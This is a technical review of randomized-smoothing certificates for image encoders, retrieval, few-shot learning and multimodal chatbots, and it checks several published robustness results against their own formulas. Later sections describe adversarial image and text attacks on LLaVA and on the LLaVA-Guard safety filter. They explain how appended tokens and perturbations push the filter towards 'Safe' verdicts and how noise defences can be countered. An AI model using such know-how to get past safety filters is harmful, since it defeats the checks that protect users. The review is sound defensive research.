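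Cohen's theorem assumes the same base classifier at x and at x + δ, but tuning on the test image produces a different classifier for each image. An attacker who perturbs the image can therefore influence the classifier as well as its input. A user should check how the certificate handles this before relying on the radius.

### Retraining the encoder with noise

The most intrusive option is to train the whole encoder on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did. A more elaborate version, the denoising masked autoencoder, first trains the encoder to rebuild images from noisy and partly hidden copies, and then fine-tunes it for classification. Deng and colleagues collected ImageNet results for the main options, all with large transformers of about 300 million parameters:

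| Method | What is trained | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | Nothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Adapter | Adapter and linear head | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| Training on noisy images | Whole network | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder | Whole network | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

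The figures come from different papers, so differences of a few points mean little. At radii up to 1.0, freezing the network does not lower certified accuracy compared with ordinary noise training, and the adapter matches the best retrained model. Retraining improves certified accuracy at radii of 2.0 and above. At a radius of 3.0, the denoising autoencoder certifies about twice as many images as the frozen classifier with a denoiser.

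These numbers leave out the largest part of the work of retraining a shared encoder. Retraining changes the embeddings, so the owner of every existing head has to retrain the head, recompute any stored embeddings and measure the margins again.

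## What has been measured when one encoder serves new tasks

Most evidence that an encoder's robustness carries over to new tasks comes from attacks. Only a few experiments compute certificates. They cover seven unseen tasks about faces (LASSI's transfer test), few-shot classification, image search and caption search. The attack results are still useful for planning a certificate because they show when a frozen encoder is stable on unfamiliar images.

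### Two theorems about linear heads

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, study a linear head with scores f(x) = W g(x), where g(x) is the embedding and W has one row of weights per class. Both of their theorems depend on the encoder's sensitivity at x, the farthest that any attack within the budget can move the embedding:

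A(x) = max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂

The first theorem bounds how much attacks can raise the expected loss, the error measure that training minimises. With probability at least 1 − ρ over a sample of n images,

attacked loss − clean loss ≤ C₁ · w · (mean of A(xᵢ)) + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n))

Here C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, C₂ is the largest possible loss, and w measures the size of the weights. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, C₁ is 2 and w is the length of the longest row of W. The theorem requires a bounded loss and images drawn independently of each other and of the head, so the head's own training images don't qualify. A statement about only the n images themselves needs neither the last term nor the independence condition.

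The second theorem concerns a single decision. No attack can change the winning class if A(x) is smaller than the linear head's margin at g(x). This is the joining rule with an exact margin. Both theorems work for Euclidean and per-pixel budgets and assume nothing about how the encoder was trained, but they don't cover heads with hidden layers.

### How closely the experiments follow the theorems

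Nobody can compute A(x) exactly for a deep network. Nern and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the most damaging direction. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the estimate can be too low, and an image that seems to satisfy the second theorem's condition may not. The last column below is therefore not certified accuracy.

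The two encoders had been trained on attacked images, one on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 and the other on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255.

| Encoder | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that seem to meet the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
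| CIFAR-100 | Landscapes and buildings | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Landscapes and buildings | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that seemed to meet the condition withstood the attack, as the theorem predicts. Many others did too, because the condition assumes that the embedding moves straight towards the nearest boundary. The shares are also imprecise. For clothing with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the paper's appendix gives 4.6% at the same budget instead of 10.1%.

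The loss bound is much looser. For CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, attacks raised the loss by 0.74, while the theorem allows a rise of 8.6. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. Across the six combinations, the bound was 12 to 55 times larger than the measured rise.

Nern and colleagues suggest that attacks on the encoder, run before anyone chooses a task, could yield guarantees for later heads. But a guarantee needs an upper limit on A(x), and an attack gives only a lower one. Smoothing could supply an upper limit, but it would take a lot of noise. Both attack budgets in these experiments allow perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. For averaged embeddings of length 1, the distance bound would need σ = 4.6 to guarantee that a perturbation of that length moves the embedding by at most 0.3.

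The estimated sensitivity is more useful as an early warning because it requires neither labels nor a head. For the ImageNet encoder, it averaged 1.3 on ImageNet itself, 2.8 on landscapes and buildings, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on clothing. Across the three new tasks, accuracy under attack fell as sensitivity rose. The sensitivity is a coarse signal, though, since enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256 raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57% but lowered the sensitivity only to 12.7. Part of that gain may come from a weaker attack, because the same per-pixel limit allows a perturbation of only half the Euclidean length when the image is half as wide and half as tall.

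### Linear probing and fine-tuning

Training only a linear head on a frozen encoder is called *linear probing*. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared it with five ways of adapting the encoder as well. They started from transformers trained on attacked ImageNet images, adapted them by ordinary training on clean images, and then attacked the results with PGD at 8/255. These are the figures for a Swin transformer, on photographs of 256 kinds of object (Caltech256) and on CIFAR-10:

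| What was trained | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 85.0% | 47.1% | 90.3% | 21.9% |
| Head and learned prompts | 86.6% | 11.5% | 98.4% | 14.6% |
| Head and low-rank additions (LoRA) | 87.2% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 13.5% |
| Whole network | 87.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

On Caltech256, fine-tuning the whole network raised clean accuracy by three points but removed nearly all the robustness. Even LoRA, which changes few parameters, removed most of it. The pattern was weaker for an ordinary vision transformer, where LoRA slightly beat linear probing on CIFAR-10 under attack (21.6% against 19.9%).

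A linear head can preserve an encoder's robustness but seems unable to create it. Hua and colleagues trained a linear head on top of a frozen, ordinary CLIP encoder, using attacked images. It classified 74.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack. On Caltech256, its accuracy under attack was 0.5%.

Inherited robustness also seems to depend on the budget used in pre-training, which was 4/255. One test used photographs of dog breeds and a stronger combination of attacks called AutoAttack. At 4/255, a linear head trained on attacked images scored 73.5%, higher than any other method that started from a random head. At 8/255 it scored 30.9%, behind a small adapter network at 36.3%. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so they are hardly new to the encoder.

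Experiments by Nern and colleagues show that fine-tuning can also improve robustness. With their CIFAR-100 encoder, linear probing kept 42.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 3.9% after fine-tuning the whole network. With their ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10, with 38.4% against 15.8% for linear probing, and on clothing, with 63.5% against 0%. The two methods were almost equal on landscapes and buildings. Fine-tuning probably did better on CIFAR-10 and clothing because the frozen ImageNet encoder was already very sensitive to enlarged thumbnails, so there was little robustness to preserve.

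Hua and colleagues propose using clean accuracy to predict whether linear probing or full fine-tuning will do better under attack. Across 51 trained models, linear probing did better when its clean accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.90. Their plot pairs every linear model with every fine-tuned one for the same dataset, so many points share a model and the evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests.

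A further experiment combined the two approaches by training the head on attacked images first and then fine-tuning the whole network on them. Average accuracy under attack over five datasets was 46.3% with this method, compared with 40.0% when fine-tuning started from a random head. This works well for a single task, but it gives each task its own encoder, so any certificate for the shared encoder no longer applies.

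### Few-shot classification and image search

Few-shot classification is a direct test of transfer because the network is tested on classes it wasn't trained on. Pautov and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in a dataset and certified it on others. For birds, they trained on 100 species and tested on another 100. They also used a reduced ImageNet, with 64 training and 20 test classes, and a similar split of CIFAR-100. In each test, the network chose among five classes, given one or five labelled examples of each.

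They certified 500 images per dataset with σ = 1.0 and batches of 1,000 noisy copies, adding batches until the nearest prototype was clear. This setting is favourable for a certificate because the network had seen images with the same level of noise during training, and the new classes came from the same image collections. Certifying a bird photograph took 0.04 seconds with batches of 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000.

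The radii from this method are modest even when the classes are well separated. For example, if two prototypes have length 1 and are at right angles, an averaged embedding equal to one of them, with the other as its nearest alternative, gives a margin of 0.71 and a certified radius of 0.89σ. The published accuracies depend on whether the code uses the faulty margin formula discussed earlier.

RetrievalGuard's image search, which also used σ = 1, can never certify a radius above 1.35σ. Its embeddings have length 1, so a query's distances to the nearest wrong image and the nearest right one differ by at most 2, and the formula gives a radius of 1.35σ for a difference of 2.

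LeFCert, the few-shot method from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, uses a frozen CLIP encoder and protects against altered labelled examples, not altered test images. The basic version, one of four, needs no smoothing and covers an attacker who can replace up to T examples completely. LeFCert-L assumes each change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.1 and smooths the encoder with σ = 1.0, and LeFCert-LD adds a diffusion denoiser. LeFCert-C assumes the same attacker as the basic version but certifies many test images together, which gives a tighter result because the attacker must choose one allocation of altered examples for all of them. With T = 4 and classes drawn from ImageNet, this raised the certified share from 71% to 85%. The table shows certified accuracy for the other three versions, with five classes drawn from ImageNet and ten examples of each.

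| Altered examples (T) | Basic, any change | Smoothed, changes up to 0.1 | Smoothed and denoised, changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 | 96% | 66% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 62% |
| 7 | 0% | 8% | 48% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% | 28% |

With up to three altered examples, the basic version certifies more images than the smoothed versions, even against a much stronger attacker. Discarding the most extreme distances is enough in this case, and smoothing only lowers accuracy. The smoothed versions become useful once the attacker can alter half of one class's examples, provided the changes are tiny. A change of length 0.1 is enough to shift 650 colour values by one step each on the scale from 0 to 255.

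These percentages come from 50 test images, so the 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The denoiser had also been trained on ImageNet. At T = 7, the denoised version certified 28% on birds and 6% on the CIFAR-100 classes.

The smoothed certificates also omit sampling error. The algorithm allows each altered example's embedding to move by at most 0.08, the limit given by the Lipschitz bound. But the system estimates each average from 1,000 noisy copies, which guarantees an error of at most about 0.15 at a failure probability of 0.001. To account for this error, the certificate would need many more copies or a larger allowance.

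### Fifty ImageNet classes: which vector is smoothed?

Xia and colleagues compared their cosine certificate with majority voting on 50 ImageNet classes. Both methods used frozen encoders with the booster, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The first four numeric columns give certified accuracy.

| Encoder | Cosine, radius 0.5 | Vote, radius 0.5 | Cosine, radius 1.0 | Vote, radius 1.0 | Embeddings stable enough for radius 1.0 |
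|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.6% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 53.0% | at most 9.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 81.3% | 80.9% | 64.0% | 67.6% | at most 19.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 71.3% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 54.5% | at most 4.1% |

At a radius of 0.5 the two methods are practically equal. This is surprising, because scatter in any direction affects a cosine certificate but affects a vote only if it changes the answer.

The last column, calculated from the paper's separate results for embeddings, resolves the puzzle. In the paper's formula for the decision radius, the term subtracted from Φ⁻¹(S), where S is the Gaussian robustness score, is never negative, whatever the margin. With σ = 0.5, a decision radius of 1.0 therefore requires Φ⁻¹(S) ≥ 2. An embedding with that score would have an embedding radius of at least 0.66 for a cosine of 0.5. On the same 2,500 validation images, only 9.2% of CLIP's embeddings had a radius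 of at least 0.625, yet the decision certificates cover 50.0% of the images at a radius of 1.0.

The smoothed vector therefore cannot be the encoder's embedding. Xia and colleagues describe smoothing the deepest layer's features, which here would mean the other candidate, the trained head's output. A head trained on 50 classes can discard most of the scatter unrelated to those classes, so its output is much steadier than the embedding.

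These certificates are therefore specific to the ImageNet task and don't carry over to other uses of the encoder. The near tie in the table is between two task-specific methods, so it is not evidence that a reusable embedding certificate can match a vote.

### Caption retrieval on COCO

The other task, caption retrieval, is closer to what a provider of a shared encoder would want. Xia and colleagues retrieved captions for photographs from the COCO test set by cosine similarity and certified the results in the encoder's own embedding space, with no trained head. The table gives the share of images for which CLIP's top caption was right and certified.

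| Noise level | Clean, unsmoothed | Radius 0 | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.375 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

SigLIP 2 did better, with 32.4% certified at a radius of 0.125 and σ = 0.125. Accepting any of the top five captions raised CLIP's 19.6% only slightly, to 21.6%.

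Xia and colleagues attribute the gap between COCO and ImageNet to smaller margins on COCO. Training pushes the 50 ImageNet class prototypes apart, but many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so a wrong caption often scores almost as well as the right one. Their plots show COCO images clustered at small margins. The two tasks also smooth different vectors, which must account for some of the gap.

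However, small margins make the results hard to explain. The next table uses the paper's formula to calculate how steady an embedding must be, measured by the mean cosine between its clean and noisy versions.

| Margin | Mean cosine needed for any radius | For a radius of σ | For a radius of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9988 | 0.99998 | above 0.999999 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.9991 | 0.99998 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.988 | 0.9995 |
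| 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.961 | 0.998 |

An ImageNet photograph with CLIP's average radius at σ = 0.25, including the booster, has a mean cosine of 0.92. It would need a margin above 0.40 to get any decision radius. The two similar captions in the earlier example, which scored 0.30 and 0.27, had a margin of 0.05.

The 9.3% certified at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 is a sharper test, because that radius is 2σ. If the percentage is of all 5,000 test images, it amounts to about 465. Geometry limits how large the margins of these images can be, provided the same list of captions is searched for each one.

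When two images with embeddings z₁ and z₂ each retrieve their own caption, their margins against each other's captions are u · z₁ and −u · z₂, where u is the unit vector pointing from the second caption's embedding towards the first's. These margins add up to u · (z₁ − z₂), which cannot exceed the distance between the image embeddings. If both margins are at least 0.75, the image embeddings must be at least 1.5 apart, and at most nine unit vectors can all be that far from one another.

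So at most nine of the 465 images can have a margin of 0.75 or more. Each of the others needs a mean cosine of about 0.997 or higher for a radius of 2σ. At the same noise level and with the same booster, 0.0% of the 2,500 ImageNet photographs reached even 0.993. The booster was trained on ImageNet photographs, so there is no reason to expect higher mean cosines for COCO photographs.

The larger retrieval radii therefore do not fit the paper's formula at any plausible margin. SigLIP 2's 16.0% at the same radius and noise level does not fit it either. CLIP's share is also oddly flat, at 9.3% for both 0.375 and 0.5, which means that almost no image has a radius between the two. The calculation may have used a different vector, as it did on ImageNet, or the code may contain an error. Xia and colleagues plan to release the code on publication. Until someone has checked it, the COCO figures are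 not reliable evidence that an embedding certificate protects caption search.

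## Systems that generate text or actions

A chatbot such as LLaVA-1.5 takes an image's patch vectors as input and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text it uses to choose the next. A small change in the embedding can change an early token, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

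Nobody has a formula for the margin of such a head, because its boundaries are not planes and the language model has billions of parameters and no useful proven Lipschitz constant. Without a margin, a cosine bound on the embedding proves nothing about the answer. For example, even if a certificate guarantees a cosine of at least 0.99 between the clean and attacked embeddings, one can define a decoder that answers "stop" at the clean embedding and "go" at another embedding within the permitted angle. Real language models are probably better behaved than this decoder, but a proof would require a numerical bound on how much their output can change within that angle.

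The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that certificates suit single perception components and that certifying the whole text generation process remains difficult. In practice, people either sort the answers into a few classes and take a vote, or certify the encoder and test the rest of the system with attacks.

### Sorting answers into classes

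A vote over complete sentences fails for the same reason as a vote over embeddings, which is that there are too many possible outputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token answers. Seferis and colleagues therefore pass each answer to an *oracle*, a classifier that maps text to a class and is usually another language model. If the user's question stays fixed, the chatbot and the oracle together form an ordinary image classifier, so majority voting applies. This holds even if the chatbot picks its tokens at random, because Salman's lemma applies to scores between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a given noisy image leads to a harmless answer.

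They propose three sets of classes:

- **Harmful or harmless.** The smoothed system outputs a label, whereas the user wants a reply. If 90% of noisy copies lead to harmless replies, the vote is "harmless", but a reply picked at random is harmful one time in ten. An operator should therefore return only a reply that the oracle has labelled harmless.
- **Robot commands.** A service robot may have a short list of actions, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", and the oracle only has to correct typing errors. Seferis and colleagues did not test this. Each certificate would cover one command given in response to one image.
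- **Clusters of meaning.** The first answer starts a cluster. The oracle compares each later answer with the stored ones and either adds a vote to a matching cluster or starts a new one. The largest cluster wins.

Cohen's theorem requires a fixed classifier, but here the classes are clusters that depend on which answers come first. An operator can avoid this problem by storing one answer from a first batch, then using the oracle to count how many answers in a fresh batch match it. The certificate then guarantees that more than half of the noisy answers to an attacked image would still match the stored one.

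### When the oracle makes mistakes

Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the oracle labels harmless. If the oracle mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate e, then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

Seferis and colleagues put the lower confidence bound on q into this formula to get a lower bound on p. When q is above one half, the correction makes the radius larger, because symmetric errors move a large majority towards one half. They conclude that an operator who knows only that e is below one half can safely use q itself.

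Both results depend on the symmetry. An oracle that misses 30% of harmful answers and never mislabels a harmless one will label 80% of answers as harmless when only 71% are. The formula also requires the exact error rate e, not just an upper limit, because a value that is too high overstates p.

A safer correction subtracts the largest possible share of mislabelled answers from q. The table compares the options when the lower bound on q is 0.90 and the error rate is 5%.

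| What the operator assumes | Lower bound on the share | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (certify the oracle's label) | 0.90 | 1.28σ |
| Both error rates are exactly 5% | 0.944 | 1.59σ |
| At most 5% of this image's noisy answers have a wrong label | 0.85 | 1.04σ |

The guarantee in the first row doesn't require knowing the error rate, but it ensures only that the oracle's verdict stays the same. The oracle in the tests was Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Seferis and colleagues expect such models to be nearly perfect at this task but give no measured error rate.

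### How many answers to generate

Generating text is slow, so the number of noisy copies matters more here than for a classifier. Seferis and colleagues approximate the lower confidence bound on a vote share p by p − z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. Putting this into the formula for the radius gives an approximate law for the average radius over many inputs:

radius with n copies ≈ (1 − 1.64 · z/√n) × radius with unlimited copies

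The law predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. The constant 1.64 is an average over vote shares. Calculated directly, the constant is 1.3 at a vote share of 0.9 and 2.5 at 0.7, so the law can be quite inaccurate for a single image.

They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and 40 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. Each request came with an image that an attacker might alter to make the model comply. On average, 100 noisy copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave, as predicted. Certifying with 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics cards, and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. The copies don't depend on one another, so the cards can process many at once.

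This test is easier than it looks, because the harmful request is in the text, where the model can refuse it however noisy the image is, and because the radii are small compared with common attacks. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed 1.60, whereas an attack that changes each pixel by at most 2/255 can reach a length of 4.6 on a 336 by 336 image. Even so, one of the four requests plotted individually got no certificate, because the model complied on most of the noisy copies.

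### Joint changes to image and text

These guarantees do not cover an attacker who can also edit the question. Text can be smoothed on its own. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes votes over prompts with randomly substituted synonyms and certifies a class label against changes to up to a certain number of words. However, it first cuts the prompt down to its most important words, and the certified number applies to that shortened prompt.

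Separate certificates for an image and its accompanying text do not guarantee the decision when an attacker changes both. Suppose a classifier's vote share is 0.9, an attack on the text can lower it to 0.7, and an attack of length σ on the image can lower it to 0.61. Neither attack alone changes the majority. If the attacker changes the text first, the image attack starts from 0.7, and the guaranteed share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7) − 1) = 0.32.

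Chaining the two bounds in this way is valid but wasteful. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive the exact worst case. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace tokens in the text. For each noisy text z, let γ(z) be its probability after the text attack divided by its probability before. The worst region is again a half-space of image space, but its boundary now depends on z. For an image attack of length r, the boundary lies b(z) standard deviations from the clean image, where

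b(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · (log t − log γ(z))

The operator chooses a single t for all texts so that the average of Φ(b(z)) over noisy copies of the clean text equals the measured vote share. The guaranteed share after both attacks is then the average of Φ(b(z) − r/σ) over noisy copies of the attacked text. If the text hasn't changed, γ(z) is always 1 and the result is Cohen's bound.

Delattre and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a pair of image and text "Safe" or "Unsafe". They used a collection of hateful memes to build 400 examples in which the image and the text are each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker may append a limited number of tokens to the text and change the image within a limited Euclidean distance. The certificate guarantees that the filter still flags the pair under these attacks. The averages below cover 100 examples for which at least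 one method gave a non-trivial certificate.

| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. MMCert, an earlier method that deletes random parts of both inputs, certified none of 100 examples even when it kept half of each input, because deletion destroys the combination that makes the pair unsafe. Results are much weaker if the attacker may edit any token instead of only appending tokens, with the average falling to 0.33 tokens. This is unsurprising, since changing a single word, such as "love" to "hate", can change what a meme means.

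### What the low threshold does

The image radii look far larger than others at similar noise levels, mainly because the filter does not take a majority vote. It flags a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies, about one in 22,000, are classified as unsafe. Lowering the threshold from one half to this level adds 3.91σ to the image-only radius. The averages in the table must come from σ = 1.0, because no radius can exceed 3.61 at σ = 0.5, the other level tested. The image-only radii average only 3.99, and a majority vote would reduce each one by 3.91, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

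A low threshold can make sense for a filter, where missing an unsafe pair may be worse than a false alarm, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone did not trigger "Unsafe" verdicts, but they did not report how often the smoothed filter flags ordinary harmless pairs at this threshold.

The threshold also makes live use slow. If an attack pushes the score down to just above 0.0046%, 10,000 noisy copies have only a 37% chance of producing even one "Unsafe" verdict. Raising that chance to 99% takes 100,000 copies. At the reported image-smoothing speed of 156 seconds per 10,000 copies on an H100 graphics card, each input would take 26 minutes.

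The researchers also attacked the smoothed filter at the certified budgets and raised the average probability of a "Safe" verdict to 74%. One sentence in the paper defines this figure as the share of successful attacks, which would contradict the theorem, but the researchers discuss it as a probability. A majority vote would typically have failed at that level. The test also could not have confirmed the certificate, because it estimated probabilities from 1,000 copies, too few to tell 99.995% from 100%.

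### Certifying the encoder and attacking the chatbot

Xia and colleagues smoothed only the image encoders of two open chatbots, LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B, and left the language models unchanged, because they considered smoothing a whole chatbot too computationally demanding and too difficult. With the Gaussian Smoothness Booster attached, each system averages the embeddings of eight noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.25, and the language model runs once on the average. For LLaVA, the time per image rises from 0.53 seconds with one copy to 0.89 with eight.

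They compared this with two encoders trained on attacked images. FARE is the encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues' *Robust CLIP*, and TeCoA is an earlier one trained to match attacked images with the right captions. The three attacks, M-Attack, FOA and AttackVLM, alter an image so that its embedding resembles that of a different image the attacker chose. Each could change every colour value by up to 16/255 and had full access to the encoder and the booster. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes.

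| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 92.4% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 55.4% | 24.8% | 25.8% |
| FARE, smoothed | 93.4% | 75.6% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% | 67.4% | 29.0% | 33.6% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 88.2% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Smoothing reduced the share of images for which LLaVA named the attacker's chosen class under FOA from 81.0% to 0.2%. On 100 images under FOA, OpenFlamingo wrote acceptable captions for 1% with the original encoder, 57% with the smoothed one, 20% with FARE and 21% with TeCoA. The advantage of smoothing was smaller on science questions, where LLaVA can often work out the answer from the text. Under M-Attack, the smoothed encoder and FARE both scored 47%.

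The comparison puts FARE at a disadvantage because Schlarmann and colleagues worked with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 32/255, the smoothed original encoder dropped to 35.2% under FOA, and smoothing FARE gave the best result, 48.4%.

The cosine between clean and attacked embeddings cannot substitute for a margin. Under FOA, this cosine averaged 0.63 for TeCoA, slightly above the smoothed encoder's 0.60, yet LLaVA was right on 29.0% of images with TeCoA and 87.2% with the smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images makes the embeddings less compatible with the language model.

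### How far the attacks lie outside the certificate

An attack that changes every pixel value in a LLaVA-sized image by the full 16/255 has a Euclidean length of 36.5, which is 137 times CLIP's average certified radius of 0.267 (for a cosine of 0.5, with the booster at σ = 0.25). An attack that changed each value by a random amount within that budget would still have a length of about 21, or 79 times the radius.

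Eight copies are also far too few for a certificate. At α = 0.001, the sampling bound for averaged embeddings allows an error of 1.67, which is larger than the length of the embedding itself. The accuracies in the table therefore measure only how well the system withstood three particular attacks.

Stronger attacks might do much better. Averaging eight noisy embeddings without the booster already raised accuracy under FOA from 3.8% to 70.4%, which suggests that random noise disrupts these perturbations. An attacker can counter this by optimising over many noisy copies at once. All three attacks also aim at a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any wrong answer. In Xia and colleagues' direct attacks on CLIP's boosted embedding at σ = 0.5, perturbations of length 8 pushed the cosine below 0.5 on 95% of images. That test used a different noise level and type of budget, so it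 does not predict LLaVA's accuracy, but it shows that perturbations much shorter than 36.5 can greatly change the averaged embedding.

For the classification task, an operator could get a real certificate by running LLaVA on every noisy copy and voting over the ten class names. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25, the certified radius would be at most 0.80, and the longest attack that the 16/255 budget allows is 46 times as long.

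## Checking a certificate before relying on it

The COCO retrieval radii in the previous sections failed a test that needed only the paper's formula and some geometry. Several of the six checks below take as little work, and each catches a different failure. A radius can be an overestimate, or it can be correct for a model, image or attack other than the one that matters.

### 1. Is the number an estimate or a bound?

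Computing a valid radius requires a lower confidence bound on an average over the noise. If the code uses the plain sample average, the radius is too large about half the time instead of 0.1% of the time.

Xia and colleagues seem to omit the bound for their Gaussian robustness score, but the resulting error is probably small. If the scores of individual noisy copies have a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 10,000 copies is typically off by 0.0005, which changes the radius by about 0.006σ when the score is 0.96. The choice of bound has a much larger effect.

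Suppose 10,000 copies give an average score of 0.96 and the head is a caption search with a margin of 0.5. Without correction, the decision radius is 0.25σ. For a failure probability of α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) = 0.0186 from the score, where n is the number of copies, and this lowers the radius to 0.07σ. The radius falls this much because a margin of 0.5 requires a score above 0.933 for any positive radius, and the correction removes most of the 0.027 by which the average score exceeds that threshold.

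A bound that takes the variance into account recovers most of the loss. The empirical Bernstein inequality subtracts

s · √(2 ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the sampled scores.

| Treatment of the average score | Score used | Radius for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (no guarantee) | 0.960 | 0.25σ |
| Hoeffding | 0.941 | 0.07σ |
| Random bits with the Clopper–Pearson bound | 0.954 | 0.18σ |
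| Empirical Bernstein, s = 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.21σ |
| Empirical Bernstein, s = 0.196 (the largest possible) | 0.951 | 0.15σ |

The variance-based bound is tighter than Hoeffding's here, even when the scores have the largest variance possible with an average of 0.96. The operator has to choose the inequality before looking at the sample, or split α among all the inequalities tried.

One can test the code by running it on a dummy encoder that returns the same vector for every image, so that all the cosines are 1. The code will report an infinite radius if it uses the plain average and a finite one if it uses a valid bound.

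A certificate based on an averaged embedding must allow for sampling error in the whole vector, and many noisy copies are needed to keep that error small relative to a small margin. For 768-dimensional embeddings of length 1 and α = 0.001, the sampling bound that Wu and colleagues prove requires 1.4 million copies to reduce the error to 0.005, a tenth of a margin of 0.05.

For image search, Wu and colleagues divide α by four before applying this bound. Four may be too small, because the search picks the nearest gallery image after sampling, and an image may come first partly because of its own sampling error. Dividing α by the number of gallery images is safer. At their settings, with a gallery of 10,000 images, this raises the allowance per image only from 0.017 to 0.022.

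Some methods predict a radius to reduce sampling. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares its predictions with sampled radii and finds them too large for 19% to 23% of test images, by 27% to 37% on average. Such predictions could help an operator decide which images to certify, but they are not certificates.

### 2. Is the certified model the deployed one?

A certificate covers one combination of encoder weights, denoiser, head, noise level and image resizing. It is valid only if the live system uses enough noisy copies to reproduce the smoothed output. Xia and colleagues use 10,000 copies for their certificates but eight for their chatbots. Going from eight copies to 64 raised the average cosine between clean and attacked embeddings only from 0.590 to 0.609, while the time per image rose from 0.89 to 4.04 seconds. More copies seem to add little protection against that attack, but a guarantee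 needs them because the sampling error with 64 copies could still be as large as 0.59 in an embedding of length 1. Reducing that bound to 0.05 takes about 8,900 copies, or roughly eight minutes per image at the measured time per additional copy.

Accuracy on clean images can reveal that a deployed system is not the smoothed model the certificate covers. In the ImageNet test with CLIP at σ = 0.5, the voting method has a clean accuracy of 95.6% without smoothing and a certified accuracy of 86.8% at radius 0 with it. If a deployed system is as accurate as the unsmoothed model, it may be running without the noise.

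The base model must also treat each noisy copy independently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. This classifier can receive a certificate during the first million calls and then violate it. A service that adapts to recent traffic has a milder form of the same problem.

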